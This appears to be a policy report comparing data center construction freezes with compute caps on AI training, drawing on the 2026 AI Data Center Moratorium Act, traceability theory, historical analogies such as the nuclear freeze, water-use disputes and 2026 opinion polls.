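# Construction freezes and compute caps: public understanding and political support

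## What is a construction freeze, and what is a compute cap?

Current AI needs a great deal of computing, and people who want to slow its development have proposed two ways to restrict that computing. A construction freeze would stop the building of new data centers, and a compute cap would legally limit how much computation a company may use to train a single AI model.

A construction freeze has become a popular cause in the United States. Data centers were a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, the Times Republican reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), and after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, a group of them gathered outside the Capitol to demand a national halt. Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, had made a similar call days earlier, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*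 (2026). The proposal for a compute cap goes back at least to March 2023, when more than 1,000 executives, scientists and researchers signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

### Data centers, training runs and their units

A data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers that do work for people elsewhere, along with the electrical equipment that powers them and the cooling systems that remove their heat. Companies have run data centers for decades to store email, process payments and stream video. AI has made them larger and much more power-intensive. Rep. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, said in *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (Office of Rep. Pallone) that data centers' electricity use doubled between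 2017 and 2023 and could pass 15 percent of all American demand by 2030.

A data center's size is usually given in megawatts (millions of watts), the rate at which it draws electricity. One megawatt is roughly the average draw of 800 American homes, so a 20-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 16,000 homes.

The computers in a data center do two different jobs for AI, training and inference. A model is a large collection of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers. The computers feed the model a batch of text or other data, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is the everyday use of the model after training. The numbers stay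 fixed, and each question takes only a little computation, though a popular product may have to answer billions of them. Much of the hardware can do either job, and an operator can often switch it from one to the other without anyone outside the building noticing.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting the FLOP it uses from start to finish. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. The totals are too long to write out conveniently, so people use powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

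A rough calculation shows how the two units relate. Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. A 20-megawatt data center has power for about 14,000 of them. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 percent of their top speed. Over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the building performs

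14,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the same run continues for 200 days, the total computation doubles, but the building still draws 20 megawatts. A limit in megawatts therefore only partly limits the size of a training run, because a company can run it for longer. A limit in FLOP does not limit the size of a building.

### The choices inside a construction freeze

A construction freeze is a temporary or open-ended halt to permitting, connecting or building new data centers. Each kind of halt affects different projects. If a county stops issuing permits, developers who already have one can continue. If a regulator refuses new connections to the electricity grid, most projects stop, but perhaps not those that bring in gas turbines. If a legislature forbids building, it can stop even projects already under construction. Any level of government with power over one of these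 steps can impose a freeze, as New York did by order in 2026.

The drafters must also decide how big a facility has to be before the freeze covers it, because a threshold set too low would include the server room of an ordinary business. They must then decide how long the freeze lasts and what ends it, which may be a date, a finished study, a new law or a test that each project can pass on its own.

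This last choice matters most for AI, and politicians who all favor a freeze give very different answers. Pallone wants a national one until there is a way to ensure that data centers do not harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills." Sen. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed a statewide freeze in August 2026 after visiting the site of a planned OpenAI data center. Newsweek reported that he would lift it only for projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, do not pollute or make noise, and come without secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals for developers. In practice, his proposal is closer to a building standard than to a halt. Neither man's conditions limit what the computers are used for, so a company that could afford to supply its own clean power and treat its own water could satisfy either of them and then train any AI model it liked.

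### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March 2026. The bill ties its construction freeze to AI itself.

The bill covers any facility that meets either of two tests. The first test is whether the site develops or operates AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define, and it has no minimum size. The second is whether the site can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either racks of at least 20 kilowatts each or cooling systems that bring liquid to the components. The second test applies regardless of what the machines compute, so a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would qualify if it could draw enough power. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by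 dividing a campus into 19-megawatt sites.

From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading of these facilities "may not commence or proceed." The words "or proceed" mean that projects under way must stop too, with no exemption for half-finished buildings. The bill does not define "upgrading." *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, describes a ban on new data centers and on the expansion of existing ones, which suggests extra halls and extra land. But the bill's definition of a data center includes the equipment and the server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones could well count as an upgrade. This matters because newer chips do more work per watt, so a freeze that allowed replacements would let capacity keep growing.

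The freeze has no end date. It lasts until Congress enacts one or more further laws, and those laws have to achieve a good deal:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity."
- Workers must share in the gains from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
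- Any data center that a company builds or upgrades afterwards must not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It must create union jobs and take no government subsidy, and the affected communities must have the power to reject it.

One of the new laws must also state expressly that the freeze is over. No Congress can bind a later one, so a future majority could repeal the whole act without meeting any of these conditions. But because the freeze has no expiry date, it would stay in force if Congress deadlocked, whereas a freeze with an expiry date would lapse.

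An obvious worry about an American freeze is that companies would build the same data centers abroad. The bill would also have the Secretary of Commerce prohibit exports of computing hardware, from semiconductors to finished computers and networking gear, for use in AI data centers or in training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those listed above. Since the United States itself would not have those laws when the freeze began, it is hard to think of a country that would qualify. The bill would therefore ban AI hardware exports to nearly every country at first, a much larger intervention than its title suggests.

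Enforcement is lighter because the text sets no fines, though the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on each AI data center covering eleven required items, including water, energy, greenhouse gases, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and land deals. The report would not have to give the number of chips on the site or the amount of computation they perform.

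In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI." The bill's findings quote the 2023 letter on pausing training and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Given these concerns about what AI companies train, it is odd that the bill prohibits data center construction and that no operative clause mentions training runs as such.

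The moratorium has few sponsors in Congress so far, and none are Republicans. Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone. Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 9442, on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors, listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By late August it had 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Pallone was not among them. Neither bill has left committee. Rep. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, one of the original nine, was among those who urged passage outside the Capitol on 17 November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027 and its unfinished bills expire with it, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in the next one.

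Hawley's call does not mean he supports this text. Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed about possible allies, distinguished a coalition that demands accountability from developers from "one prepared to halt construction nationally." Hawley had earlier cosponsored an accountability bill, the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source to keep their costs off household bills.

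### Compute caps and reporting thresholds

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train one AI model. The limit may be absolute, or the law may let developers exceed it with a licence. If a legislature set the cap at 10^26 FLOP, a company could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP without asking permission, but a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to shrink it, get a licence if the law offered one, or cancel it.

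A reporting threshold can use the same number as a cap, but it is much milder. A developer who exceeds it must disclose the training run, or test the model and share the results, but may still go ahead with a run that a cap would forbid. In the example, the second company would file its papers and train its model at full size. Caps and reporting thresholds are easy to confuse in a news story, since both can be described as "rules for models above 10^26." In the rest of this report, "cap" does not include reporting thresholds.

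Writing a compute cap requires more than choosing a number. Developers train models in stages, typically a long first stage on text followed by further rounds that sharpen particular skills. They may also start from an older model or train a new one on another model's output. If a law counted only the first stage, companies could move computation into the later ones. A cap on each run also doesn't limit how many runs a company carries out. Computation is also only a proxy for what a model can do. As engineers get more ability out of each operation, a fixed cap allows increasingly strong models, so someone has to keep lowering it. The 2023 letter used GPT-4 as its line instead of a number, but left others to define "more powerful." The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a separate bill that Sanders has also sponsored, likewise targets AI systems rather than buildings.

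A freeze limits future capacity for all uses, while a cap limits one use of existing and future capacity. If Congress passed S. 4214 tomorrow, weather forecasters waiting for their supercomputer would be held up along with the chatbot companies, but an AI developer could begin the largest training run in history the next morning on chips it already had. Under a cap instead, construction would continue, but that training run would be illegal in any data center, old or new. The effects of a freeze would grow as demand outgrew the supply of data centers, eventually reaching everyone who needs computing. A cap would apply in full from its first day to the handful of companies whose plans reach the limit, and most other users of computing might never notice it.

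Which of the two would slow AI more is a technical question. As political demands, they also have to meet standards of legibility, support and durability. Legibility is how easily an ordinary person can see what a measure stops, whom it affects and who decided it. Support can be measured in polls and in actual votes, and the results can differ because many people will tell a pollster they favor something that has no influence on how they vote. That influence is called salience. Durability is whether a measure stays in force after the people who passed it lose power or conditions change. It is the hardest standard to judge in advance, since a freeze or a cap would have to outlast the next election as well as a fall in electricity prices, or a recession in which a half-built data center looks like lost jobs.

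## Why is a building easier to oppose than a training run?

R. Douglas Arnold's well-known theory of traceability, set out in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), explains much of why the public understands a construction freeze more easily than a compute cap. Arnold argued that voters punish or reward an official when they notice an effect, can connect it to a government action, and can name the official responsible. If any of these conditions is missing, the official is fairly safe. Members of Congress know this, so when they have to impose a burden on voters, they prefer to put many steps between the vote and the burden, for example by leaving the painful decision to an agency.

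Researchers have seldom tested the idea, according to *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint that tests it with two survey experiments. Some of the best evidence comes from two 1930s jobs programs that Brian Hamel compared in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid people directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidized jobs at private firms. The first program won votes for the Democrats, who had created it, but the second had no discernible effect on voting.

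### What the neighbors can trace

A proposed data center satisfies Arnold's conditions unusually well. Its neighbors can watch crews clear the land and later hear the cooling fans. They can also picture its size. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers, cites one that compared an 800-megawatt campus to a "new city" because its power use would be almost five times that of everything else in the area, from houses to public buildings.

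Residents can also often take their objections directly to the officials who decide. A developer usually needs a rezoning, building permits and a grid connection, and often asks for a tax break. Each requires a decision on a particular date, and in many counties a handful of elected commissioners decide by recorded vote at a meeting residents can attend. Some complaints are harder to trace to a data center, though. A household whose electricity bill rises cannot easily tell how much of the increase comes from a data center and how much from fuel prices or storm repairs.

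A training run does not meet the first condition. It changes nothing that people nearby can perceive, and the finished model reaches the public months later, perhaps as a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Any harm comes from someone using the model. A paralegal who loses her job to AI notices the loss, but to blame a training run she would have to trace it back through her employer, the software it bought and the model inside that software. Even then, she could not tell whether a smaller run would have saved her job. The other two conditions fail because an American company needs no permit to begin a training run, so there is no official decision to oppose, no hearing to attend and no commissioner to vote out. The paralegal could blame Congress for failing to act, but that blame is shared among its 535 members.

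Traceability also affects how politicians see the two remedies. If a county board rejects a data center, the people who fought it can see the empty site and thank the board members by name, though construction workers who wanted the jobs can also blame them. If Congress passed a compute cap and it worked, the public would see nothing, because the benefit would be that a model was never trained. But the few companies that had to cancel their plans would know whom to blame. A legislator therefore has less to gain from a cap than from a construction freeze, even if voters like both.

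### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

An H100 can draw 700 watts. The rest of the server, the networking and the cooling roughly double this, to an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The whole run then draws 140 megawatts, and over 694 hours it uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. An average American home uses around 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, so the run uses as much electricity as roughly 9,000 homes do in a year. The same run would use less electricity on newer chips.

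| Fact about the run | Value | Could a neighbor find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Power the site can draw | 140 megawatts | Often, from permits or utility filings |
| Electricity used | 97 gigawatt-hours | Only if the company or utility publishes it |
| Number of chips | 100,000 | Only if the company announces it |
| What the chips are doing | Training one model | No |
| Length of the run | 29 days | No |
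| Total computation | 10^26 FLOP | Only if the developer discloses it |

The size of the site's power connection is the fact a neighbor can most easily learn, but it has the least to do with a compute cap. The site could draw the same 140 megawatts whether its chips were training one model that exceeded the cap, training ten smaller models that the cap allowed, or answering customers' questions. Residents can catch a developer violating a construction freeze by looking for a crane, but only an auditor with access to a company's records can tell whether it has exceeded a cap.

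Comparisons with household electricity use depend on whether they measure power or total energy. During the training run, the site draws as much power as more than 110,000 homes, but the energy it uses over the whole run would supply only 9,000 homes for a year. Both figures are correct, and a campaigner would probably cite the first and a developer the second.

### Wind turbines and votes in Ontario

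There is good evidence that voters punish governments for visible structures nearby. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Leah Stokes (2015) studied wind turbines in the Canadian province of Ontario, where the Liberal government's Green Energy Act of 2009 took away local councils' power to block them. Developers built where the wind was strong and landowners would agree. Communities could neither refuse a turbine nor easily attract one, so Stokes could treat the placement as a natural experiment, in which something outside the researcher's control sorts people into groups almost at random.

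Stokes's data covered 6,186 voting precincts, averaging 350 voters each, in the 26 districts where developers had proposed turbines. By the 2011 election, 184 precincts had a proposed or working turbine, including 52 with a working one. She followed every precinct through the 2003, 2007 and 2011 elections and measured how much further the Liberal vote fell in precincts with a proposed or working turbine than in the others. She checked the result by using wind strength, which has no obvious connection with how people vote, to predict where developers would propose turbines, and by comparing similar precincts with and without a proposal nearby.

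The Liberals lost about 4 to 5 percentage points in precincts with a proposed turbine and 8 to 10 in precincts with a working one. Using the second method, Stokes found a loss of 8 points within 3 kilometers of a proposed turbine but no detectable effect at 4 kilometers. Voters mostly blamed the government responsible for the policy. The federal Liberals, who had no say over it, lost only 1 or 2 points near the same turbines.

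All this came to about 6,050 votes, which may not have changed the result in a single district. But the Liberals lost their majority by one seat, the press blamed the turbines, and in 2012 the government froze its wind policy, even though 90 percent of Ontarians had supported wind energy in their region in a 2010 poll. Stokes argued that opponents who live and vote close together can block what most people want. Opponents of a data center also live close together, but people who worry about large training runs are scattered across every district, so they could not take ten points from an incumbent in any set of precincts.

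Visible structures can win votes too. UConn Today, in *More Wind Energy Infrastructure = More Votes for Incumbents*, reports that incumbents in Minnesota gained an average of 1.8 to 9 points between 2008 and 2018 in precincts that got at least one turbine. *Not in My Backyard?*, a study of congressional elections, likewise found that wind construction helped Democratic candidates. Ontario's Liberals had overruled local councils, which may explain some of the anger there. Nearby construction seems to make voters' reactions stronger and easier to direct at particular politicians, and whether voters are angry or grateful seems to depend on what they think they gained. A county that welcomes a data center for its tax revenue could reward the officials who approved it.

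### The nuclear weapons freeze

A campaign for an abstract limit can become popular even if voters can't see what it would limit from their homes. The American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze did so in the early 1980s, on a scale that no AI campaign has approached.

Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, wrote the founding document of the nuclear freeze campaign. Peace groups had been asking the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them in 1979 that most Americans would agree if the halt also applied to the Soviet Union. The demand fit into one sentence, and Oregon's version asked both countries to "immediately halt the testing, production, and further deployment of all nuclear weapons." On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms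 Race—Fund Human Needs."

That fall the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the country's voters. It won in every state but Arizona and in all but three of the localities. New Jersey approved it with 66 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, Oregon with 61.5 percent, according to *Oregon awaits the freeze* (Matassa, 1982), and California with 52.3 percent. None of the measures bound anyone to a freeze. Oregon's, for example, required the governor to write a letter to President Reagan.

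Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a nuclear freeze resolution with a milder text, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but only after Reagan's supporters won an amendment ending any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described the result as non-binding and largely symbolic. Voteview's summary of the text lists so many qualifications that the United States could have kept modernizing and deploying its weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. The Senate rejected a similar resolution, Reagan won reelection in 1984, and his administration never negotiated a nuclear freeze.

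Accounts differ on what the campaign achieved. Wittner credits it with pushing Reagan toward talks and with influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose agreements with Reagan and George H. W. Bush brought large cuts in both arsenals. *Calling to Halt*, a book chapter on the campaign, agrees that it softened Reagan's policy but concludes that it failed to stop testing, production or deployment. The chapter's assessment seems more accurate about the demand itself. Wittner himself says the movement had faded from public view by the late 1980s, when the main agreements came, and Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting them.

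The nuclear freeze shows that an abstract limit can win mass support. It is less encouraging for a compute cap than it looks, because nuclear weapons fully meet two of Arnold's conditions: governments order them, and everyone knows who the president is. The first condition was harder to meet, since few Americans ever saw a warhead, but they knew what one had done to Hiroshima, and volunteers showed them a film about what one would do to San Francisco. AI companies are private, and there are no such images of the disasters people fear from large training runs. Waging Nonviolence (2025) listed human-centered stories and a galvanizing disaster among the things an AI safety movement needs.

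Wording also matters, because "Stop" is easier to chant than "no more than 10^26 FLOP," and a cap would still permit much of what its supporters fear. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful models, seems to have drawn this lesson. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group explains that it organizes around a pause because a movement needs one clear demand. Advocates could present a cap as the legal mechanism for a pause and keep the number out of the slogan, much as nuclear freeze campaigners left missile counts to the negotiators. They would still have to address the concern that rivals would get ahead. In one New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent of Americans favored the nuclear freeze, but the numbers roughly reversed if it would leave the Soviets ahead.

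### What if the grievance is wrong?

People can vote on a visible grievance even when it is mistaken. Some Ontario voters believed that wind turbines made people ill, which peer-reviewed research did not support. Critics of the campaign against data centers think it rests on a similar error about water.

In her bestselling book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's entire population. Andy Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, correctly argued that this was off by a factor of 1,000. The error came from a Chilean government document that had labeled cubic meters as liters. Hao (2025) published a correction showing that Google's application allowed for 169 liters a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year, compared with 5.10 billion for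 the town's 88,000 residents. That is a ratio of about 1.05. Masley's own figure is 0.22, but Hao used the permitted maximum because she considered any discount a guess.

The critics are also right that the national quantities are small. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank, puts data centers at less than 1 percent of American water consumption. Willison's *The AI water issue is fake* quotes Masley's estimate that they used about 0.2 percent of the 132 billion gallons of fresh water the country consumed each day in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) puts on-site use alone at about 2 percent. That figure is probably wrong, because the same report estimates on-site use at 17 billion gallons in 2023, which is roughly 0.04 percent of a year's consumption at Masley's daily rate.

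National totals matter less than local supply, because data centers mostly buy treated water from local utilities. Those that cool by evaporation need far more water on the hottest days, when other customers also use more, and utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants to meet that peak. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) found that the median large data center in its sample withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times as much as a large office building. On its peak day, a data center can use 3 to 30 times its average, whereas a hospital usually uses less than 3 times its average. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, that might have exhausted the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. Location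 adds to the problem: two-thirds of data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress, according to *Water & Data Centers* (Water Foundation, 2026).

Residents also make mistakes because companies and officials withhold the figures. In 2022, an Oregon city fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid revealing how much water a Google data center used, according to a WIRED article by Molly Taft, republished by Undark (2025). Published figures can also mislead. The Congressional Research Service cites a Meta data center in Louisiana that has registered to consume more than 23 million gallons a day, although the company expects to average 1.5 million. An opponent and a supporter could accurately quote figures for the same building that differ by a factor of about 15.

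Water use is a poor argument for a national construction freeze, but it can be a very good one for refusing a particular data center in a dry county. Developers can also address the problem with engineering. Dry cooling uses almost no water, though it needs more electricity, and some companies already cool with treated wastewater. Taft suspects that much of the anger would remain after such fixes, because people who never worry about the water used to produce a hamburger are really objecting to AI itself. If so, developers can resolve the complaint these people are making without training fewer models.

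## How strong is opposition to data centers in the polls?

Americans turned against data centers within about a year. In an August 2025 poll by Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, 43 percent of registered voters supported a new data center near where they live and 42 percent opposed one. By August 2026, 75 percent were opposed.

Other pollsters have also found opposition rising, but they disagree about how high it is. In June 2026, opposition to a nearby data center was 34 percent in one national poll and 65 percent in another. It is also easy to confuse three separate views: objecting to a data center near one's home, thinking the country should stop building so many, and wanting a law that halts construction. Only the last is support for a construction freeze, and a person can hold it without holding the others.

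### A year of repeated questions

The best evidence of change comes from polls that repeat the same question. Heatmap Pro has asked its question four times with identical wording, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February 2026, about 70 percent in May and 75 percent in August. For the last wave, Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message from 8 to 13 August. Common Dreams reported that strong support fell from 13 percent to 4 percent over the year, while strong opposition reached 61 percent. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats.

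Opposition is lower in Politico's polling, which asks about a data center within three miles of a person's home, but it has also risen fast, from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October (Politico, *Poll*, 2026). After the first wave, *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) reported that data centers weren't unpopular nationwide. According to E&E News, many of the more than 2,000 people in Politico's early polling would have accepted a data center even if it raised their electric bills a bit.

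The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adult citizens in two surveys whether they would support or oppose new data centers in their area. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 49 percent were opposed and 21 percent supportive among 1,330 people surveyed from 17 February to 20 March. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent were opposed and 14 percent supportive among 1,320 people surveyed from 16 June to 19 July. Each survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the 12-point rise in opposition is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, from 42 percent in the first survey to 39 percent in the second.

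Wisconsin voters' views of data centers have become more negative and more partisan. The share of registered voters who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 78 percent in August 2026, according to *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026). The October question also mentioned that Microsoft had just dropped a project after local opposition. If that affected the answers, it probably made them more negative, so the real rise may be slightly larger. Over the same period, the share rose from 56 to 94 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 64 percent among Republicans.

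Opposition to local data centers persisted after the midterm campaign ended. In Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* (2026), a survey of 1,129 likely voters from 21 to 23 June, 52 percent opposed a data center in their community and 39 percent supported one. In Rasmussen's *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, a survey of another 1,045 from 15 to 17 November, 57 percent were opposed and 35 percent were in support. The five-point rise in opposition is only slightly more than chance could produce with samples of that size.

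### Near home or anywhere?

People object to many large facilities near their homes, so some of this opposition is not specific to data centers. To test this, Gallup asked similarly worded questions about data centers and nuclear power plants in the same survey, conducted from 2 to 18 March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent opposed a local data center and 53 percent a local nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

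Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found that only 8 percent of people who oppose data centers know of one near their home, as Axios reported. Yet 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of at least one, according to a Pew Research Center report cited by Fortune (2026). Five miles is farther than many people would call "near," but the gap suggests that a lot of Americans live fairly close to a data center without knowing it. Proposed data centers may be much easier to notice than long-standing ones, because proposals come with public notices, hearings and yard signs.

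Most opponents of data centers don't want them in other people's neighborhoods either. Blue Rose Research, a progressive polling firm, ran a survey in February for the advocacy group Climate Power. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 52 percent said they would not support data centers near areas where people live, and only 8 percent objected just to having one in their own community. Those 8 percent have little reason to want a national freeze, because they could accept a data center in another county.

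When pollsters ask about the whole country, they also find more opponents than supporters:

- Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers 2,702 registered voters, surveyed from 3 to 7 April. Fewer than four in ten supported building data centers nationally.
- Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) covers 1,000 adults, surveyed from 21 to 26 May. Asked about "continuing to build more data centers in the U.S.," 62 percent were opposed and 38 percent in support.
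- YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* from 28 to 31 August. In it, 51 percent called new data centers bad for the country and 20 percent called them good.

Volcovici and Lange reported that 64 percent of the 4,531 people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing. That result is harder to use as a measure of opposition, because someone who wants the same data centers built more slowly would also disagree.

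### Support for a legal halt

A voter can dislike data centers and still not want the government to ban them, so pollsters need to ask about a freeze separately. From 12 to 20 August, Marquette asked 891 registered voters in Wisconsin whether they would support banning data center construction for "at least a year." Overall, 67 percent were in favor and 33 percent opposed. Support was 83 percent among Democrats, 67 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans. These figures describe only Wisconsin, a closely divided state. The margin of error is 4 points for the full sample and larger for each party, so the Republican result is close to a tie.

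Polls in two more Democratic states found more support than opposition for a freeze. In a DHM Research poll of Oregon voters that VanderHart (2026) reported in August, two-thirds supported temporarily blocking new data centers for AI. From 17 to 23 June, the Siena Research Institute asked 1,120 New York voters about a bill for a one-year freeze on permits for large data centers. Forty-six percent said it would be good for the state and 21 percent said it would be bad, according to *Long Islanders support data center moratorium, poll reveals* (Clukey, 2026) in Newsday. The other 33 percent were in the middle, didn't know enough or declined to answer. Among 412 Long Island voters, the split was 47 percent to 19 percent.

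There is less national evidence of support for a freeze. Heatmap reported in 2026 that a majority supported a nationwide halt to new construction. Milltown found that 49 percent favored a temporary freeze and 16 percent opposed it. In the same poll, 38 percent said they would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose one. At least 15 percent must therefore have favored a freeze without opposing a data center near them. Axios (2026) took this to mean that many voters are wary of the pace and terms of construction but do not reject data centers outright.

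People may also choose a freeze because the poll offers nothing milder. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI regulation, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters from 17 to 19 July. When the choices included a freeze and "clear rules" on transparency, community input and bills, 57 percent preferred the rules, according to ARI (2026). The description made the rules attractive, since it included protection from higher bills and no drawbacks. But another question in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) had a similar result. In that question, 42 percent said data centers bring benefits but need stronger rules, 29 percent wanted communities to limit their construction, and 14 percent wanted communities to support it.

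The second question in Rasmussen's June survey measures which level of government people trust to decide on data centers. It asked whether Congress should pass legislation to regulate construction nationally or leave the issue to state and local governments (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). Someone who wants her county to ban data centers would pick the second answer, and so would someone who wants her county to welcome them. The result can therefore be true alongside Heatmap's majority for a nationwide halt, even though Rasmussen concluded that voters "don't want Congress getting involved."

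Still, it is a warning for supporters of the Sanders bill, because Congress would have to impose the freeze. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should lead on regulating AI in general, 52 percent chose the federal government over the states. Voters may see data centers as a local matter and AI as a national one.

### Why polls from the same month disagree

Much of the disagreement between polls comes from whether the pollster lets people say they have no view. In March 2026, Gallup found 71 percent opposed to a local data center, while Annenberg found 49 percent in a survey with overlapping dates. Almost everyone in Gallup's survey picked a side, but 30 percent of people in Annenberg's said they neither supported nor opposed construction.

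One way to compare such polls is to calculate the share opposed among respondents who took a side. For Annenberg's first survey, that is 49 ÷ (49 + 21), or 70 percent. The table shows this share for other polls from 2026, including the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute.

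| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Oppose locally | Support locally | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb–20 March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 71% | About a quarter | About 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 65% | 24% | 73% |
| Milltown, in Axios | June | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| National Security Institute | June | 65% | Under 20% | Over 76% |
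| Rasmussen Reports | 21–23 June | 52% | 39% | 57% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 61% | 14% | 81% |

The three polls from late winter agree closely when undecided respondents are excluded. Gallup's 71 percent and Annenberg's 49 percent therefore reflect nearly the same public opinion. The neutral option also explains why a freeze looks so much more popular in Wisconsin than in New York. Marquette's respondents all chose a side, and 67 percent favored the ban. In Siena's poll, 46 percent thought the freeze would be good and 21 percent thought it would be bad, so 69 percent of those who took a side supported it. Don Levy, who directs the Siena institute, thinks the third of voters without a firm view "could be wooed." Gallup's format does not show how many such people there are.

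The summer polls still disagree after the same adjustment, so something else must explain the difference. Rasmussen surveys likely voters, while Annenberg surveys adult citizens. Rasmussen's question also begins by describing data centers as "needed to meet the demand" from AI, which may increase support for them. Milltown's clients include companies that need data centers, which is a reason for caution but does not show that the firm slanted its questions.

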